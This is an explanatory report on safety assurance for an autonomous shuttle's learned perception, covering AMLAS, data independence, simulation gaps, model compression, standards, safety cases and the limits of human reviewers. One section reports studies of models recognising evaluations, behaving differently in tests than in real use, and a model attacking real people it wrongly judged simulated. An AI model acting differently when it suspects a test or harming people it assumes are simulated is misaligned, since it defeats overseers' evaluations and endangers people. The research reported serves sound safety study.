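- It reports a sign that does not exist in fewer than 1% of frames.
- It places each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

These requirements depend on the rest of the car. At 30 frames a second, a 1% false-alarm rate allows a phantom stop sign about every three seconds, so the braking software has to wait until a sign has been detected in several frames. The 95% figure is also ambiguous, because two detectors can both score 95% on pooled frames and have different effects on the car. Suppose the camera takes 100 frames of each sign. One detector misses five scattered frames of every sign, and the car always stops. Another misses one sign in twenty in all 100 frames, because branches hide it, and the car drives through. A requirement for the shuttle should therefore count missed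 people as well as missed frames.

Stage 2 combines the three requirements into one score, mean average precision, which reflects how many signs the detector finds, how many of its reports are right and how accurately it locates the signs. In the example, the score must be at least 0.90. Paterson and colleagues warn that one threshold is rarely enough for safety, and they want engineers to show that meeting this one guarantees the three original requirements. An approver should ask to see that demonstration, because in a combined score accurate positions can make up for missed signs.

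### Data and labels

Teams using AMLAS check data for relevance, accuracy, balance and completeness. In the stop-sign example, the car will drive in Britain, but the images were taken in Germany with a different camera, so the team has to remove signs that British roads do not use and argue that the cameras are comparable. The team also adds synthetic images of heavy rain because there are too few real ones, and merges some rare wildlife warning signs into a single class to balance the data.

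Merging classes makes their sizes more even but removes the distinctions between them. That may be harmless for wildlife signs, but merging wheelchairs, prams and scooters would cause the same problem as SafeTRANS's single label for adults and children. Testers can find such errors by breaking results down into finer groups than the training labels.

Labels can also be wrong. The National Academies mention missing boxes, badly placed boxes and wrong names, any of which can damage a network's performance. Errors in the test labels are worse for an approver, because if a labeller and the network both overlook a person behind a parked van, the test records no error. A second team can relabel a random sample without seeing the first labels. If it finds that the first team missed 2% of pedestrians, those labels cannot support a claim that the network misses fewer than 1%.

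A network can also get the right answer for the wrong reason. The National Academies describe one that distinguished bears from dogs partly by the snow in the background. A shuttle's network might likewise learn to associate pedestrians with zebra stripes. Testers can expose this by placing people where there are no stripes.

### Keeping the test data independent

When developers choose the candidate with the best test score, that score tends to overstate its performance, even if everyone is honest. Suppose they train 20 networks that each truly miss 5% of pedestrians, and test each on 1,000 pictures of pedestrians. If the networks' errors are unrelated, the best will typically appear to miss about 3.7% by chance. The developers would need to test that network on fresh data to see that it still misses 5%.

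Paterson and colleagues keep the verification data away from the developers until they consider a model ready for release. SCSC (2022), a British professional network for safety-critical systems, allows verification data to overlap with the developers' data, but the University of York's *Verification of the learned model* requires that test data not overlap with the learning data. York's rule is better for a deployment decision.

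Training and test data can be too similar even when they share no files. A shuttle moving at 5 metres a second travels only half a metre between frames taken a tenth of a second apart. If one frame goes into training and the next into the test, the network has practically seen the test frame already. The test owner should separate the data by route, day and, where possible, the people shown. A typical sign of leakage is an excellent test score followed by much worse performance on the first new street.

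Verification data also stop being valid for testing once developers have learned from them. If the shuttle fails on 30 images and the developers study them before retraining, those images have become development data. The test owner then needs new images, and collecting them costs money and is easy to skip just before a launch.

AMLAS deliberately fills the verification set with difficult cases, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light. This is a good way to find weaknesses, but a 4% miss rate on such images does not mean a 4% miss rate in service. A crash-risk calculation that uses the figure needs to correct for how often those conditions occur.

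### Building scenarios

A scenario describes a situation the shuttle might encounter, such as a cyclist overtaking while a passenger steps off the kerb. Engineers develop scenarios from expert knowledge, accident records and everyday driving. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* recommends testing common scenarios as well as difficult ones, and describes European projects that let testers search several scenario databases at once.

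The number of combinations grows quickly as features are added. The stop-sign example uses four levels each for rain, fog and glare angle, and three each for ambient light, obstruction and damage to the sign. That makes 4³ × 3³ = 1,728 combinations for a stationary object. One more feature with four levels would raise the total to 6,912. Some combinations are impossible, but a street with several pedestrians has far more features than a sign.

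Software can generate scenarios in bulk, but one of Song and colleagues' interviewees warned that scenarios optimised to be critical can become unrealistic. If a shuttle fails when three children appear from nowhere, the failure does not necessarily reveal a weakness that matters, and the developers could waste months on it.

Engineers can use the *Good–Turing* estimate to judge how much a collection lacks. It puts the chance that the next observation belongs to a new type at roughly the number of types seen exactly once, divided by the total number of observations. If the shuttle's recordings contain 20,000 encounters with people, and 60 types of encounter occur only once, then about 60/20,000, or 0.3%, of further encounters will be of a type missing from the collection. With one encounter per km, the fleet would have some 3,000 of these in its first month. The estimate depends on how finely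 engineers divide the types, and it is reliable only if the recordings resemble the service. It does not indicate which missing types are dangerous.

### From simulation to public roads

Nearly all of Song and colleagues' interviewees described a sequence of tests in which real parts gradually replace simulated ones. Teams often go back to an earlier setting when the software changes. For the shuttle, the sequence might look like this:

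| Setting | What is real | What it can show | What it can miss | A sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software simulation | The shuttle's software | Planning errors in thousands of scenarios, including dangerous ones | Sensor effects and hardware delays | A simulated success becomes a failure on the track |
| Hardware in the loop | The shuttle's computer, fed with simulated signals | Delays, overload and communication faults | Real light, rain and road surfaces | Frames arrive late or not at all |
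| Closed track | The whole shuttle, with dummies for people | Braking distance and sensor range | How people behave in traffic | The shuttle stops for one dummy but not another |
| Public road | The shuttle, streets and people | Situations nobody planned | Events too rare to occur during the test | The safety driver steps in during a scene missing from the collection |

Interviewees reported that software and hardware faults often force them to restart tests. The test owner should count an interrupted run as a failure until someone has explained the interruption. If the shuttle's computer crashes mainly in crowded scenes, for example, discarding the interrupted runs removes the cases that matter most.

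Mathematical proof can supplement these tests. With a tool called DeepCert, engineers model fog as a change to the image with strength ε. They can then prove that no fog weaker than a given ε changes the detector's answer for any image in the verification set. In Paterson and colleagues' illustration, the detector meets its requirement up to ε = 0.5. An approver still needs to know what thickness of real fog corresponds to 0.5, and whether the modelled fog resembles real fog. The proof covers only the images in the set, and such methods do not yet work for many of the large networks that industry uses.

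### When the tested model is not the one on the vehicle

Developers train networks on powerful computers, but a vehicle has less memory, less power and little time to respond. They therefore convert the network to run in other software and often compress it. They may store its parameters less precisely (*quantisation*), remove some of them (*pruning*), or train a smaller network to imitate the large one (*distillation*). These steps can change what the network does, as SafeTRANS warned and one of Song and colleagues' interviewees noted.

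Quantisation, which stores a network's parameters at lower precision, can change the network's decisions. Suppose the parameters in one layer lie between −1 and 1, and a shuttle's computer stores each in 8 bits, which allows 256 values. Neighbouring values are then about 0.008 apart, so rounding moves a parameter by up to about 0.004. These small errors pass through many layers and can alter the final score. If the shuttle brakes only for scores above 0.5, it might brake for a pedestrian whom the original network scores at 0.503 but not when the quantised network scores the same pedestrian at 0.497.

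Compressing a neural network can change which pedestrians it detects while barely changing its average score. Suppose the original network misses 100 of 10,000 recorded pedestrians and the compressed one misses 102. The compressed network may miss the same 100 and two more, or it may miss 40 whom the original detected and detect 38 whom the original missed. If most of those 40 were children, the averages would hide a serious change. Engineers should run both networks on the same recordings and examine every case where they disagree.

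Timing can change as well. The shuttle in the first section stopped within 7.5 metres if it reacted in half a second. If the vehicle's computer needs another 0.2 seconds, the shuttle travels one metre further, even if the network recognises every pedestrian correctly. Tests on a laboratory computer would not reveal this delay.

In Paterson and colleagues' example, the car's computer needs TensorFlow Lite, a reduced version of the software used in development, and the conversion quantises the parameters. The engineers repeat the verification tests on the vehicle's hardware and recheck the three original requirements. Song and colleagues' interviewees also retest after compression, but in simulation. These tests would miss the extra delay if the simulation ran on an office computer.

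The cleanest solution is to treat the compressed network, running on its intended computer, as the release candidate and to accept only results from that combination as final evidence. The developers can still use earlier results to find faults. They would also have to repeat any proof about the original network, because it does not automatically hold for the compressed one.

### When simulation differs from the world

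A simulator can be accurate for one purpose and misleading for another. If it gives the shuttle the exact position of every pedestrian, it can test whether the shuttle chooses a safe path but not whether the cameras would have found those pedestrians. The people Song and colleagues interviewed considered perception especially hard to simulate, because shadows, reflections and sensor behaviour all affect it, and errors in perception carry through to planning and control.

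The gap can also arise during training. Developers simulate dangerous scenes because they cannot collect enough real ones, and the National Academies warn that a network may then perform worse on real images. If developers train and test in the same simulator, the training and test data share its mistakes, so the network might recognise simulated raincoats perfectly and still miss real ones.

Engineers can measure part of the gap between simulation and reality by repeating real tests in simulation. Suppose they put a shuttle through 60 braking tests on a track and recreate each one. In the 54 dry tests the stopping distances match, but in the six wet ones the real shuttle takes 1.5 metres more to stop. Grouping the results by weather shows that the simulator is unfit for braking tests in the wet, which the average difference of only 0.15 metres would hide.

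This check is weakest where simulation is most useful, in scenarios too dangerous to stage. For example, testers cannot send a real child out from behind a van to check whether the simulated child was realistic. A moving dummy can test the braking and some of the sensing, but it cannot show whether a child would hesitate, turn back or fall. The approver should therefore know which simulated results are close to a physical test and which are extrapolated.

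Newer techniques narrow the gap. With *3D Gaussian splatting*, engineers reconstruct a recorded street from many small, soft-edged blobs of colour and can view it from new angles. Interviewees reported that materials, reflections and objects that change shape still cause problems. A *world model* is a network that learns to generate driving scenes. It may produce richer traffic than hand-built software, but somebody must then validate the learned behaviour of the test equipment itself. If it learned from the shuttle's own recordings, it may also lack the unusual vehicles missing from them.

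*Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* requires a record of how engineers validated every tool used to produce a result, including the scenario selection, the track equipment and the models of sensors and people, but it does not specify how they should validate them. Song and colleagues' interviews show that practitioners struggle with both simulation and conversion, but they do not measure the size of either gap.

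### Models that recognise a test

Some robots now use general-purpose models that can interpret instructions and reason about what they see. Such a model may also reason about whether it is being tested. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

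The 96% figure means that the evaluation provides little evidence about how the model behaves when it does not identify its situation as a possible test. It does not mean that the model behaved differently in 96% of cases, or that it would recognise a test on a vehicle. The remaining 4% of cases may also differ from the rest in other ways, so comparing the two groups would not establish whether identifying a possible test changes the model's behaviour.

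Models do not always behave better when they recognise a test. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models' decisions in safety tests and in comparable real use at OpenAI. All six succeeded less often in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose shifted the success rate substantially, in one direction when the stated purpose was correct and in the other when it was false. A model's belief about a test's purpose may therefore matter more than whether it notices the test.

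A model can also mistake real people for simulated ones. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) studied a security incident in which a model attempted an attack on real people, and found that the model often reasoned, without valid grounds, that such people were simulated.

None of this applies directly to an ordinary camera network that only marks pedestrians. It may behave differently in simulation because the images look different, but not because it has inferred the test's purpose. The concern would apply if the shuttle used a general-purpose model to decide how to pass a blocked lane. Testers could run that model on recorded real scenes and matching simulated ones and look for systematic differences. They could also compare its decisions in tests with those in service, as Hsu and Arnesen did.

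### Aviation's learning assurance and other standards

Paterson and colleagues designed AMLAS mainly for networks that learn from labelled examples before deployment, not for large language models. Aviation's equivalent, *learning assurance*, is narrower still. SAE International and EUROCAE, two standards bodies, have worked on a joint standard since 2019, with the American number ARP6983 and the European number ED-324. The draft presented in SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) leads engineers through roughly these steps:

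1. They analyse the hazards of the aircraft function and grade its parts by the consequences of failure. Aviation's grades run from A, for catastrophic consequences, to E. If the learned part needs grade A or B, they cannot use the standard.
2. They set requirements for the whole system that determine the necessary performance, data quality and development process.
3. They draw a boundary around the learned part. This "machine learning constituent" contains one or more models and the data processing needed to run them, and engineers assess it as a unit.
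4. They train the model from labelled examples before deployment. The more serious the consequences of failure, the more objectives they must meet and the more records they must keep.
5. They build the model into software or hardware and apply aviation's existing standards to the conventional parts.
6. They treat the deployed model as fixed software, which either qualifies, possibly with recorded open problems, or does not.

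The last step is less strict than it looks. The draft defines safety through performance thresholds and accepted errors, so a model can qualify and still make mistakes within those limits. The ceiling in step 1 is the more important protection. By the same logic, a shuttle could not rely solely on a learned component to prevent a fatal collision, and its designers would need another safeguard, such as a conventional obstacle detector.

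The standard is unfinished. Its first ballot drew about 1,800 comments, and the committee then aimed to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* still lists it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. An analysis of what reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) would require is due in mid-2027. Separately, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has managed a two-year research project on how applicants could demonstrate learning assurance.

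For industry generally, ISO/IEC's *Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024) distinguishes three uses of AI. Engineers can put AI inside a safety function, use a conventional safety function to guard equipment that AI controls, or use AI to design safety functions. If the shuttle's network decides when to brake in an emergency, that is the first use. If a simple laser scanner can stop the shuttle whatever the network decides, that is the second, and the manufacturer can base much of the safety argument on the scanner. TR 5469 is a technical report, so it contains no requirements that a manufacturer could claim to meet.

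ISO/IEC TR 5469 remains current until its intended successor, the ISO/IEC TS 22440 series, replaces it. The series keeps the same scope and, according to BSI, the British standards body, also considers how security threats can affect safety. ISO/IEC plans to put requirements in Part 1 and examples in Part 3, and it closed the comment period on the committee draft of Part 3 on 11 April 2026. For road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800, on safety and artificial intelligence, addresses the verification and validation of learned components. AMLAS informed its development.

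### Assembling the safety case

Engineers often draw a safety case as a diagram in *goal structuring notation*. The diagram starts with a main claim at the top, such as "the pedestrian detector meets its safety requirements on the six routes". Smaller claims support it, and each branch ends in evidence. The diagram also shows the context in which a claim holds and the assumptions behind it. AMLAS supplies a template diagram for each of its stages.

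The evidence should suit the kind of requirement. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* distinguishes three kinds in vehicle regulations. For a specific requirement, such as a minimum following distance, the manufacturer can list every test with its result and explain how it chose the tests. For a general requirement, such as avoiding all reasonably foreseeable and preventable collisions, the manufacturer also needs to argue which collisions meet that description. For a soft requirement, such as driving steadily enough not to confuse others, the manufacturer describes how the vehicle responds and supplies reports that the authority can spot-check.

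Templates save work but make it easy to produce a safety case that looks complete when it isn't. A team can copy an argument from another vehicle without noticing that it depended on a different camera. AMLAS also assumes that the earlier hazard analysis found the right safety requirements. If that analysis missed children leaving school, the case could have sound evidence for every claim and still omit the school crossing. An independent reviewer should therefore read the assumptions before the test results.

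The evidence for AMLAS is encouraging but thin. Teams have applied it to a system that recommends sepsis treatment, to a wildfire alarm and to emergency braking for pedestrians. These projects show that engineers can carry out the method, but they don't show that it prevents accidents. When another team applied AMLAS to software that helps diagnose prostate cancer, a hazard emerged only during deployment. The software could correctly classify a sample as cancerous but mark too little of the affected tissue, so the team returned to its original hazard analysis.

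### Deciding when there is enough evidence

Song and colleagues' study gives a rare view of how companies make this judgement. They interviewed one expert from each of nine companies in Sweden, China, Germany, Britain, Japan and Belgium, for 45 to 75 minutes. Most of the companies had more than 10,000 employees, and one had no more than ten. The researchers took their themes from the transcripts rather than from a prepared list, and arranged 13 challenges in four groups:

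| Group | Challenges | What interviewees do about them |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing scenarios | Incomplete coverage; unrealistic generated scenarios; databases that lack real traffic's variety | Add road recordings and generated scenarios |
| Matching reality | Simulation differs from the world; perception is hard to test; models change between development and vehicle | Improve simulators; adapt the model and test it again |
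| Running tests | Unstable systems; failures that will not repeat; difficult access to data; limited time and equipment | Upload data remotely; no general remedy for failures that will not repeat |
| Justifying a decision | Unclear acceptance criteria; weak safety arguments for learned systems; few comparable benchmarks | Use structured arguments; call for shared standards and benchmarks |

No interviewee could say in general when evidence is sufficient. One compared results with requirements set before testing. Others looked at scenario coverage, or at whether the vehicle kept behaving as expected as mileage grew. Two relied partly on engineering experience when the boundary was unclear. Two said that time and resources influenced how much they tested, although such limits do not make the evidence sufficient.

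The study interviewed only nine experts, seven of whom the researchers recruited through their own contacts. The researchers relied on the experts' accounts without inspecting the companies' tests, and one employee may not know everything a large manufacturer does. The study therefore cannot show how common these problems are, or that no company has solved them. It does show that similar difficulties recur in very different firms. One interviewee already used goal structuring notation and still found the top claim hard to settle, because "safe enough" can require ethical, legal and organisational judgement as well as test results.

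## What human reviewers catch and miss

Much of the evidence in a safety case depends on human reviewers judging whether learned behaviour is acceptable. For the shuttles, reviewers might watch simulated drives, check the rules that limit the shuttle, or study images that highlight what the network responded to. Researchers have tested people on similar tasks, mostly with games, letters and medical scans rather than vehicles. Participants did worse than people usually expect of human reviewers, though some of the experiments also suggest better ways to organise reviews.

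### The arithmetic of a review

Suppose engineers run the release candidate through 10,000 simulated scenarios, and 20 of them contain a serious fault, such as braking too late for a child. A reviewer watches them all, finds 70% of the faults and wrongly flags 2% of the other scenarios. With these illustrative figures,

true finds = 0.70 × 20 = 14 and false flags = 0.02 × 9,980 ≈ 200.

Only 14 of about 214 flags are real, or one in 15. At 15 minutes per flag, an engineer would need more than 53 hours to investigate them all. Six serious faults remain among the scenarios the reviewer passed.

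A second reviewer with the same accuracy would cut the misses from 30% to 0.30 × 0.30 = 9%, which leaves about two faults, and would nearly double the false flags. But the 9% holds only if the two reviewers' errors are independent, meaning the second is no more likely to miss a fault because the first missed it. If both tend to overlook pedestrians in dark coats, the second reviewer will catch far fewer of the faults the first one missed.

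### Rare faults

The 70% may be optimistic, because only one scenario in 500 in the example contains a serious fault, and people are poor at finding things that seldom turn up. Psychologists call this the *low-prevalence effect*. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed it in 2005 with an artificial baggage-screening task. People missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Professional searchers usually look for rare targets too. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) puts the share of targets in cancer screening and airport baggage checks well below 1%.

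Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the routine workload of a hospital's screening service, spread over nine months so that cancer stayed rare. Radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half the cases had cancer, they missed 12%.

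The rarity of each kind of target also matters. Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The underlying study, *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014), found that each tenfold drop in frequency lowered detection by about the same number of percentage points. If the shuttle's 20 faults were of four kinds, with five examples of each, every kind would appear in 0.05% of scenarios. At the players' 27% detection rate, a reviewer would find about five faults instead of 14. Players of a game are not trained inspectors, so this result suggests a risk but does not predict how many faults a reviewer would find.

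Psychologists disagree about why people miss rare targets. Fleck (2007) reported that many misses are hasty responses, and that people catch their mistakes if they can correct their last answer. That seems to work for simple searches but not for difficult ones. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no low-prevalence effect, perhaps because its task was easy. The newer *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* holds that searchers disengage when there is little to find. A reviewer would therefore probably notice a shuttle driving straight through a dummy, however rare that was, but a bored reviewer is likely to miss one passing a cyclist 30 centimetres too close.

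### When two reviewers miss the same fault

*In simple but challenging search tasks, most errors are stochastic* (Wolfe, Hulleman and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment on whether people miss targets at random. Participants looked for a letter T among Ls and saw the same displays twice. The 34 people whose data were analysed missed 22% of isolated Ts and 31% of those in crowded clusters. If misses were entirely random, the probability of missing a T twice would be the product of the miss rates for the first and second showings. If the display determined every miss, anyone who missed a T once would miss it again. The results were much closer to chance, about 20% of the way from chance to the other extreme for isolated Ts and 30% for crowded ones.

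In the shuttle example, chance alone gives 9% joint misses and complete dependence gives 30%. Moving 20% or 30% of the way between them gives

0.09 + 0.2 × 0.21 ≈ 13% or 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.21 ≈ 15%.

The two reviewers would then miss about three of the 20 faults, not two. That is still half as many as one reviewer misses.

The estimate comes from one person looking twice at letters that were easy to see, and the result changes when targets are faint. In *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target*, 22 people searched displays that could contain two Ts. When one T was faint, they missed a T on both viewings of 17.8% of the displays, against 4.8% when both Ts were clear. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, cite earlier work in which, when one searcher missed a target, the other tended to miss it too. A second reviewer therefore helps most against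 lapses of attention and least against targets such as a pedestrian who is barely visible at dusk, whom the network is also likely to have trouble detecting.

### When the model's answer is already on the screen

Software for reviewing drives often draws a box around each person the vehicle has detected. The boxes are convenient, but they show the reviewer the network's conclusion before the reviewer has formed an opinion. This can lead to *automation bias*, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard evidence against it.

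*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues measured automation bias. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
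|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience weakened the effect, but the best group still lost almost half its accuracy. The researchers invented the suggestions and set their error rate at 12 in 40, so the losses in a clinic may differ. The comparison between right and wrong advice is still convincing because the same people read both kinds of case.

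*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* found that experts were less swayed by false AI findings than inexperienced readers were. Nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. When the AI marked an aneurysm that did not exist, the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable fell from 63% to 23%, while the share for very experienced readers stayed at 63%. The study had too few readers and cases to establish that experts are immune, and the mammography experiment found the opposite.

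False reassurance is the greater danger for the shuttles. Kunar, Watson and colleagues (2017) found that people were more likely to misidentify a mass in a mammogram when it fell outside the area the computer had marked. By analogy, a reviewer who sees boxes around four pedestrians may overlook a fifth whom the network missed. Warnings do not reliably help. According to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, clinicians reading chest X-rays followed incorrect AI advice even after being told that the system was unreliable. Stronger warnings might also lead people to make the opposite error and reject information because it comes from a machine. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, calls this *algorithmic aversion*.

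### Judging a system from selected clips

Watching 10,000 half-minute scenarios takes 83 hours, so researchers have developed *policy summaries*, which show a few moments chosen to reveal how a system behaves. A *policy* is the learned rule that determines the system's action in each situation.

One method relies on values that the system has learned. For each situation s and possible action a, it estimates Q(s,a), the total reward it expects to follow. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, define the importance of a situation as

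I(s) = highest Q(s,a) − lowest Q(s,a).

A shuttle approaching a child on a crossing might give braking a value of 0, coasting −20 and accelerating −100. The importance of that moment is the difference between the highest and lowest values, which is 100. On an empty road the values might be −1, −1 and −2, so the importance would be 1. The algorithm picks the most important moments and includes a little of what happened before and after each one.

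Amir and Amir tested their method for selecting clips on three versions of a program that plays a Pac-Man game. The versions had trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 games and scored 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points on average. Forty people watched five clips of each of two versions and chose which version they would want to play on their behalf, with a bonus for picking the better player. Their odds of choosing correctly were 12 times as high with the selected clips as with clips from the start of play, and 2.4 times as high as with random clips. In a second experiment, with 48 people, a variant that avoided near-identical clips did better than the original method when people compared the two most similar versions.

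The opening clips misled people who compared the weakest version with the strongest, possibly because the strongest took more risks early on. A transit official who takes a ten-minute demonstration ride could make a similar mistake. Participants' confidence did not reliably indicate their accuracy, and Amir and Amir suspect that people who see a short summary do not realise what it leaves out.

Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, applied a similar idea to the deployment decision itself. A *critical state* is one where acting at random would be much worse than choosing the best action. The researchers trained two policies to steer a simulated car on a motorway, one for 10,000 rounds and one for 3,000. The policies crashed at similar rates, once per 700 and once per 640 time steps, but the less-trained one failed in some simple traffic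 situations. Sixty people saw either ten critical states for each policy, random states, or a minute of driving, and then said in which situations they would take control. Only those who had seen critical states took control significantly more often from the worse policy. Their trust ratings also favoured the better policy, but that difference was not statistically significant.

In an earlier test in the same paper, 72 people judged policies for the video game Pong, most of them after seeing critical states that the researchers had constructed. People trusted a policy less when they saw it make a wrong move. A critical state missing from the set suggested that the policy had not learned to treat it as critical, but people's trust ratings did not fall significantly in that case. Some seemed to notice the omission later, since they tended to take control more often, but the evidence for that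 was weak.

This is serious for the shuttles because the system's own values determine which clips the reviewer sees. If the shuttle has never learned that a child may step out from behind a parked van, it gives all actions there nearly the same value, so the importance is close to zero and the reviewer never sees the clip. Amir and Amir acknowledge that poor systems may fail to recognise the situations people would consider important.

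Later work has found further limits. *I Don't Think So* (2021) points out that two systems can behave alike in their most important moments and still differ greatly in ability, so it summarises their disagreements instead. *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues, 2019) found that people extrapolate from clips differently depending on the context, and that choosing clips to match how they extrapolate can improve their predictions.

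In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), 20 people answered questions about groups of cooperating agents. They did better with a summary of the group's joint behaviour than with separate charts of what each agent would most likely do. Separate charts may mislead because the most likely individual plans might not fit together. Reviewers of the fleet should therefore see two shuttles meeting in a narrow street, not just each one alone. *From Actions to Words* (2025) compares written summaries with HIGHLIGHTS clips. Participants said which summary they preferred and matched a summary to one of three videos. An approver should give more weight to the matching test, because it has a right answer.

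### Checking rules instead of behaviour

Reviewers could also approve the rules that constrain a system, without watching it drive. Engineers often write such rules in *temporal logic*, a formal language for stating what must always hold or happen within a certain time. Supporters of these methods frequently call the rules interpretable. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) searched for research from 2012 to 2022 that made this claim and found 25 relevant papers, none of which had tested the claim on people other than the paper's own authors.

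Siu and colleagues then tested 62 adults, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods. Each participant saw 30 set-ups of a simple capture-the-flag game, with rules for one team's robots. They had to decide whether the rules were valid, meaning that every plan that obeyed them would win, whether some plans that obeyed them could lose, or whether no plan could obey them. On average, participants answered 45% correctly. Half the rule sets in the pool were valid, so a person who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50%.

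Participants did well on valid rules but badly on rules that permitted a loss. Siu and colleagues suggest that people stop looking once they find one plan that works. Suppose the shuttle must stop within three seconds of detecting a person in its lane. A shuttle that reacts in half a second obeys this rule and stops after 7.5 metres. A shuttle that waits a second before braking also obeys it, but needs 10 metres. A reviewer who pictures only the faster reaction would approve a rule that allows the shuttle to hit someone 8 metres away.

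Neither translating the symbols into English nor drawing the rules as a decision tree measurably improved accuracy, although people preferred the English. Those who knew formal methods scored somewhat higher on average, but they were just as confident when they were wrong. The task was new to everyone, and participants earned a small payment for each correct answer, whereas a mistake in real validation can cause an accident or lead to someone losing their job. Siu and colleagues therefore do not apply their figures to real robots. They propose letting people choose between several sets of rules rather than approve or reject one, and showing examples of the behaviour that the rules permit, though both ideas also need testing.

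### Explanations and hidden faults

A network may give right answers for wrong reasons, like the shuttle that learns to associate pedestrians with zebra stripes. Developers often offer explanations of individual answers as a way to find such shortcuts. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested three kinds of explanation in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022). *Feature attribution* highlights the parts of an image that seem to have influenced the answer. *Concept activation* estimates how much a concept named by the user, such as stripes, affected the answer. *Training-point ranking* lists the training examples that influenced the answer most.

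The researchers planted the shortcuts themselves, for example by adding a hospital's tag to all X-rays of one age group. They counted a model as faulty if adding the planted signal to other images switched the answer to the associated class more than 85% of the time. Then they asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to assess models that identify dog breeds. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend each model for deployment, from 1 for "definitely not" to 5 for "definitely". The researchers told only some of them about possible shortcuts. These were the median ratings of the faulty model:

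| What participants saw | Not told of possible shortcuts | Told of possible shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 4 | 4 |
| Highlighted pixels | 3 | 3 |
| Importance of named concepts | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 |

Explanations made people warier, but only people who had both the hint and the concept scores conclusively rejected the faulty model. Influential training examples seem to have lowered trust without improving judgement, because people who saw them gave the sound model a 3 as well.

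The explanations were also unreliable. Highlighting often marked a planted tag even when the model ignored it, and was poor at revealing when a model relied on a blurred background. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion, arguing that some explanations may reveal unknown shortcuts, and proposes a way to compare all types of explanation on this task. Even if an explanation contains the necessary information, a reviewer may miss it, and only a test with people can show whether they do.

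Explanations therefore help reviewers confirm a suspicion more than form one. A reviewer who already suspects that the network relies on the zebra stripes could also test it on people away from the stripes, without using an explanation.

### What people notice outside the test set

In most of these experiments, people searched a fixed set of material for a defect that someone else had defined. Software is better at this task because it can measure the gap between shuttle and cyclist 10,000 times without a lapse in attention. Human review is more valuable when the reviewer questions the choice of material.

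A reviewer can notice a missing requirement. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was inattentive. *Revising human-systems engineering principles for embedded AI applications* (2023) attributes the death to two design decisions. The car did not alert the driver when its vision system struggled to identify a possible threat, and it could not detect a distracted driver. The car could have passed a test of its written requirements, because nobody had recognised either function as an important requirement.

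People can also judge context. Passing one metre from a calm commuter may be acceptable for a shuttle, but passing that close to a group of five-year-olds may be alarming. Reviewers can also ask why a scenario is missing. A test set may contain no wet evenings, for example, because the simulator cannot reproduce headlights on a wet road. Asking would reveal this gap in the evidence, even though the system passed every scenario in the set.

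The evidence for these strengths comes from individual cases, not from experiments that measure how often people succeed. The missing requirements at Uber are also easier to see after the accident, and the people who designed and tested the car had not acted on them beforehand. An approver should therefore set aside time for such questions, since they may not occur to someone who is busy watching clips. One way is to ask bus drivers, wheelchair users and teachers on route 4 to list what could go wrong, before showing them the developers' list of tests, and then compare the two lists.

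### Green's objection to human oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the legal scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms used by governments. These policies assume that people can recognise and correct an algorithm's mistakes, but the evidence suggests that people mostly cannot. Green concludes that the requirement then does harm, because it makes a flawed system look safe enough to adopt and lets its makers and buyers shift blame for its errors to the people overseeing it.

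Green wants institutions to carry the burden instead. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show by experiment that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review that justification, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only with democratic approval.

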